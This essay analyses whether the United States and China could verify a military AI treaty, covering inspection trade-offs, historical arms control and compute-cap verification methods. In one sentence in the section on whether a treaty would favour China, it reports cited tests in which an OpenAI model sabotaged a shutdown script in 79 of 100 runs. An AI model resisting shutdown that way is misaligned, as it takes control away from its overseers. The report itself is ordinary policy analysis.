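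The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produce only voluntary statements, and support from the United States and China has faded. Both endorsed the first statement, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a text that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China did not, though Xi affirmed much the same principle with Biden two months later. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries signed, but the United States and China did not. China may prefer to make such promises only to the United States, but the US withdrawal looks more like a change of policy.

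### Whether a treaty would favour China

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that treaties made the Cold War less dangerous by limiting missile defences and warheads and eliminating a class of missiles. The researchers, who work at an American government laboratory, think military AI creates similar instability, but they concede that it may be too early for treaties because governments are still working out what they want from AI.

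Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the middle section, which contains their argument about verification. They expect Beijing to sign a treaty and cheat, while American law would force American companies to comply.

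That is a good reason not to rely on China's word, and the serious compute proposals don't rely on it. Still, the two countries differ in ways that inspections would only partly correct. Baker and colleagues want to protect employees who report violations, but a Chinese engineer who reported one would probably face a much greater risk than an American. A system that relied on whistleblowers would therefore expose American cheating more easily than Chinese cheating.

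Dodge and Hochberg also argue that limits would slow the leader while China caught up. If American companies could train a model with 10²⁷ calculations and Chinese companies with 10²⁶, a common cap of 10²⁶ would erase the American lead without constraining China at first. Negotiators could set unequal caps, as they did in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed Japan three tons of capital ships for every five tons allowed the United States. Japan came to resent the ratio and abandoned the treaty in the 1930s.

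Whether to give up part of a lead depends on how dangerous the race is. Dodge and Hochberg cite tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and they call controlling the spread of the most advanced AI "incredibly important". Yet they recommend that the United States go as fast as possible and deny China the technology, which would not remove the dangers of American haste.

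Their warning about shared technology is more persuasive. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme gave countries nuclear technology and training for civilian use, and some of it ended up in weapons programmes. But that technology spread because governments shared it, and a compute cap does not require either country to give the other chips or models.

### Why inspections can make a deal impossible

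Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because inspections may reveal too much. When two rivals both arm, they often end up poorer with much the same balance of power, so both should be able to gain by agreeing not to build. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they seldom do, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

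In their model, state B might arm and state A watches it. The argument has five steps:

1. Without a deal, B arms so that it can demand more from A. A may respond by attacking or by building weapons of its own, which is costly for both.
2. In a deal, B promises not to arm and A offers it better terms. B keeps the promise only if A would probably catch it cheating, which is the transparency requirement.
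3. If A's spies and satellites can detect cheating well enough, the deal needs no inspectors. Otherwise B has to open its territory.
4. Inspectors may also discover B's weaknesses. If A learns enough, it gains more by attacking or outbuilding B than by keeping the deal. B therefore limits what it will show, which is the security requirement.
5. A deal is possible only if at least one level of inspection is revealing enough for A and safe enough for B.

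Let τ be the chance that A detects cheating in a given period, λ the chance that B's secret programme succeeds in that period, and k the programme's cost. S is what the two states together save by avoiding conflict. G is B's gain from being armed, and E is the military advantage that inspections give A at B's expense. If the states would otherwise end up in conflict, and the model's small discount for delay is left out, the two requirements become

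[λ + (1 − λ)τ]S ≥ λ(G + E) − k

E ≤ S + k − λG

The first line compares what B risks losing with what it hopes to gain by cheating. The second requires that A's temptation not exceed the deal's savings. As an invented example, let λ = 0.1, k = 1, S = 10 and G = 60, and suppose A detects nothing without inspections and E rises in proportion to τ.

| A's advantage if inspections are certain to catch cheating | Lowest chance of detection A can accept | Highest chance B can accept | Is a deal possible? |
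|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 100% | Yes |
| 8 | 49% | 63% | Yes |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | Only just |
| 20 | 57% | 25% | No |

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections exposed nothing except cheating, as in the first row, the states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. A would see B's first move at once and could respond just as it would have done without the deal. The difficulty is therefore that inspectors might discover other secrets.

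The two requirements conflict only mildly when the forbidden activity is large, slow and far from military secrets. This is why reactors and enrichment plants are fairly easy to inspect. A ban on turning nuclear material into bombs would be harder to check, because the work is quick and small in scale, and might take place on any of many military bases. In AI, a compute cap resembles a limit on reactors, and a ban on adapting models to choose targets resembles a ban on making bombs.

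### What happened in earlier negotiations

The evidence from Iraq also changes the usual account of Saddam Hussein's ambiguity. Inspectors could not be sure that Iraq had disarmed without entering his palaces and questioning the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, and Washington was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

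In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam was mainly protecting himself from the inspectors, and they reject the familiar explanation that he preserved doubt to deter Iran. If they are right, Iraq is a poor example of deterrence by doubt.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Checking limits on aircraft would have required inspectors in factories that could switch from civilian to military planes. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed its military weakness, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise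 to defend it.

During the Cold War, talks in 1964 on freezing nuclear forces failed, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded once satellites could count missile silos without inspectors. Mobile intermediate-range missiles were harder to see, so Washington first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors narrower access.

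These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of it, since each case has other explanations as well. For example, relations between Washington and Moscow were also improving by 1987. The warship treaties are the most convincing evidence, because the same governments at the same conferences managed to limit only what they could see.

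Dodge and Hochberg draw a gloomier lesson from the period, noting that Germany broke the Versailles Treaty with everyone's knowledge and suffered no serious consequences. However, British and French officials believed that inspections in Germany had worked while they lasted. The larger failure came later, when nobody was willing to punish violations. Dodge and Hochberg are right that detecting violations does little good without a response, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze the response to an AI violation.

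Verification therefore conflicts with ambiguity about what a state possesses. If China wants American planners to overestimate its drones, it cannot let them see how many work. The weaker the drones, the more China would lose by allowing inspections, as Britain would have. A government could still accept inspections while refusing to say how it would respond to an attack, since inspections would not reveal that decision.

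### Checking a cap on compute

If the two governments agreed on a cap, each would first declare where its data centres were, how they were powered and how many chips they held. Arms-control treaties have long used such declarations, and outsiders can already check some of the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite pictures to identify data centres that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. A full declaration would also help a rival plan sabotage, because it would reveal how much compute each country had and where.

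Inspectors would next count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because rogue data centres are hard to find. Tracking could begin at the factory, since TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. A complete count would show how much computing power a country had, but not what the chips were used for.

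Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder but might still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Because China also makes its own chips, an agreement would need inspectors in Chinese factories, whose operations Beijing might regard as industrial secrets.

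Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification almost impossible because the same model can do civilian and military work. This is a strong objection to limits on how AI is used, but a weaker one to counting chips. They also point out that current enforcement has gaps, citing three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Such gaps would undermine a treaty, but they would also undermine the stricter export ban that Dodge and Hochberg favour, because it too depends on knowing where chips go.

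The third task is to confirm what the declared chips ran, and most of the technology for this is experimental. Some modern chips can process data in a sealed area that even their owner cannot read, and could in principle produce a trustworthy record of their work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a judgement by Heim and colleagues that such chips cannot yet verify a workload in detail unless someone looks at the customer's code or data. China would also have to trust the records produced by American chips, and its officials already suspect that the H200 has hidden flaws.

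External devices might avoid that problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each device would compute a hash of the traffic, a short number that works like a fingerprint. If anyone later changed the stored data, the hash would no longer match, but nobody could reconstruct the data from the hash.

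The inspecting country would receive only the hashes. It could pick some at random and require the owner to take the matching data to a secure facility, where trusted computers would repeat the work and compare the results. If a share p of the records is false, checking n of them finds at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 3,200 checks, the chance of finding at least one false record is about 96% if one record in 1,000 is false. If only one in 100,000 is false, the chance falls to about 3%. A large secret training project would therefore be much easier to catch than a brief adaptation of a model for military use.

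This device exists only as a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would catch secret results leaving the building but would not stop the secret work inside. Guards would have to stop anyone from carrying out a disk or running an extra cable. Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably get around most technical checks until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying are available sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

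### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Hidden data centres are the weakest point in verification. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. In one test, a program searching satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Satellite imaging needs no permission from the other country and exposes few extra secrets, so it satisfies both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements. Aircraft can capture more detail but need access to the other country's airspace, and checking electricity records requires help from its power companies.

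How much this matters depends on the cap. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in theory. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, hidden sites would reach the proposed caps in roughly these times:

| H100 chips at a hidden site | What a satellite would see | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nothing distinctive, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
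| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hotel's | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Usually recognisable | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Hard to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Satellites could therefore help enforce a cap of 10²⁷, because a site small enough to escape detection would take many years to exceed the cap. They could help little with a cap of 10²⁴, which a container of chips could exceed within a year. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a government that disguised its site might be able to hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult.

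Better algorithms will make the cap harder to check. If a dangerous model that now needs 10²⁷ calculations needed only 10²⁵ a few years later, governments would have to lower the cap, and a site with 1,000 chips could break it in ten months. Inspectors may eventually be unable to check a cap that they could check when the two countries signed. This supports Dodge and Hochberg's argument in the long run, although a treaty that worked for several years could still be valuable.

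### Why better inspections can produce less certain evidence

During the Cold War, American officials wanted verification systems that gave unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance. The game theorist Barry O'Neill argues in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that a better system can give more ambiguous evidence. A suspicious finding from a reliable system deserves more trust. But a rival that knows the system is reliable is less likely to cheat, which makes an innocent explanation more likely. Sometimes the second effect is stronger.

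Suppose an old system raises suspicion in 60% of cases when a rival is cheating and 20% when it is honest, and the rival cheats 40% of the time. A suspicious finding then means a 67% chance of cheating. A new system raises suspicion in 90% of cases when the rival is cheating and 10% when it is honest. If this deters the rival enough that it cheats only 5% of the time, a suspicious finding means a 32% chance of cheating. The finding is less conclusive, but cheating has fallen by seven-eighths and false alarms have fallen from 12% of inspections to 9.5%.

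O'Neill's model also treats evidence as a matter of degree, which suits AI because the same calculation on AI chips does not always give exactly the same answer. A repeated workload may differ slightly from the record even when nobody has cheated, so inspectors would have to decide how large a difference was suspicious. A government that expected clear proof might ignore a moderate difference, or treat it as proof and retaliate. A sensible agreement would instead give that government the right to another inspection.

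The rival holds back because it expects inspectors to notice cheating, even if they could not be certain afterwards. The inspectors' uncertainty does not itself deter the rival, as it would under strategic ambiguity.

### Proving compliance without revealing capability

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty included an early solution to Coe and Vaynman's problem. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz describe a detector that told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, so inspectors did not have to open the missile and learn how it worked.

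AI has no equivalent of the neutron measurement. Researchers are trying to work out what a model can do by studying its internal calculations, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept. A secure computer could run an agreed test on a secret model and report whether it passed without revealing the score. However, this would not prove that the military used the same model in its weapons, or that the test had shown the model's full ability.

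Simpler checks might reveal less sensitive information. Under MIRI's draft treaty, if inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm they stayed off. Inspecting idle chips would reveal almost nothing, but the owner would lose the use of them. Governments could also limit how fast groups of chips exchange data. Training a large model usually requires much more of this traffic than answering users' questions, so inspectors could check the cables without reading the data. New training methods that need less communication would weaken the limit.

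The device that Cankaya and colleagues designed protects both sides in a similar way. A passive splitter in the optical cable would let the data centre's owner see everything the device sent to the inspecting country and confirm that it contained only hashes. Neither country would have to trust a processor that the other had built. But the owner would have to keep all the original data for years, and the stored data would be an attractive target for spies.

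Hashes could also help check rules on autonomous weapons. Each time an officer approved a strike, the drone's computer could store a record of the target picture, the officer's decision and the time, and the military would give its rival only a hash of that record. After a disputed attack, the military could reveal that one record and prove that nobody had altered it. This would not show that the officer had looked carefully, and a military could generate false approvals automatically or leave some strikes out.

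Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third party that sees everything and reports only whether a state has complied. Both governments would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that the other side's spies had not penetrated it. The CIA's conduct in Iraq makes that harder to believe. Inspectors from several countries might help, but each additional country would be another possible source of leaks.

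None of these designs would make it easy to inspect a military base. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided the problem by closely monitoring civilian reactors and centrifuge plants while leaving out the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. A first agreement on compute could similarly cover commercial data centres and allow each side a small number of chips at military sites that inspectors would not enter. Each government would then have to rely on counts of chips leaving the factories to tell whether the other had exceeded its allowance.
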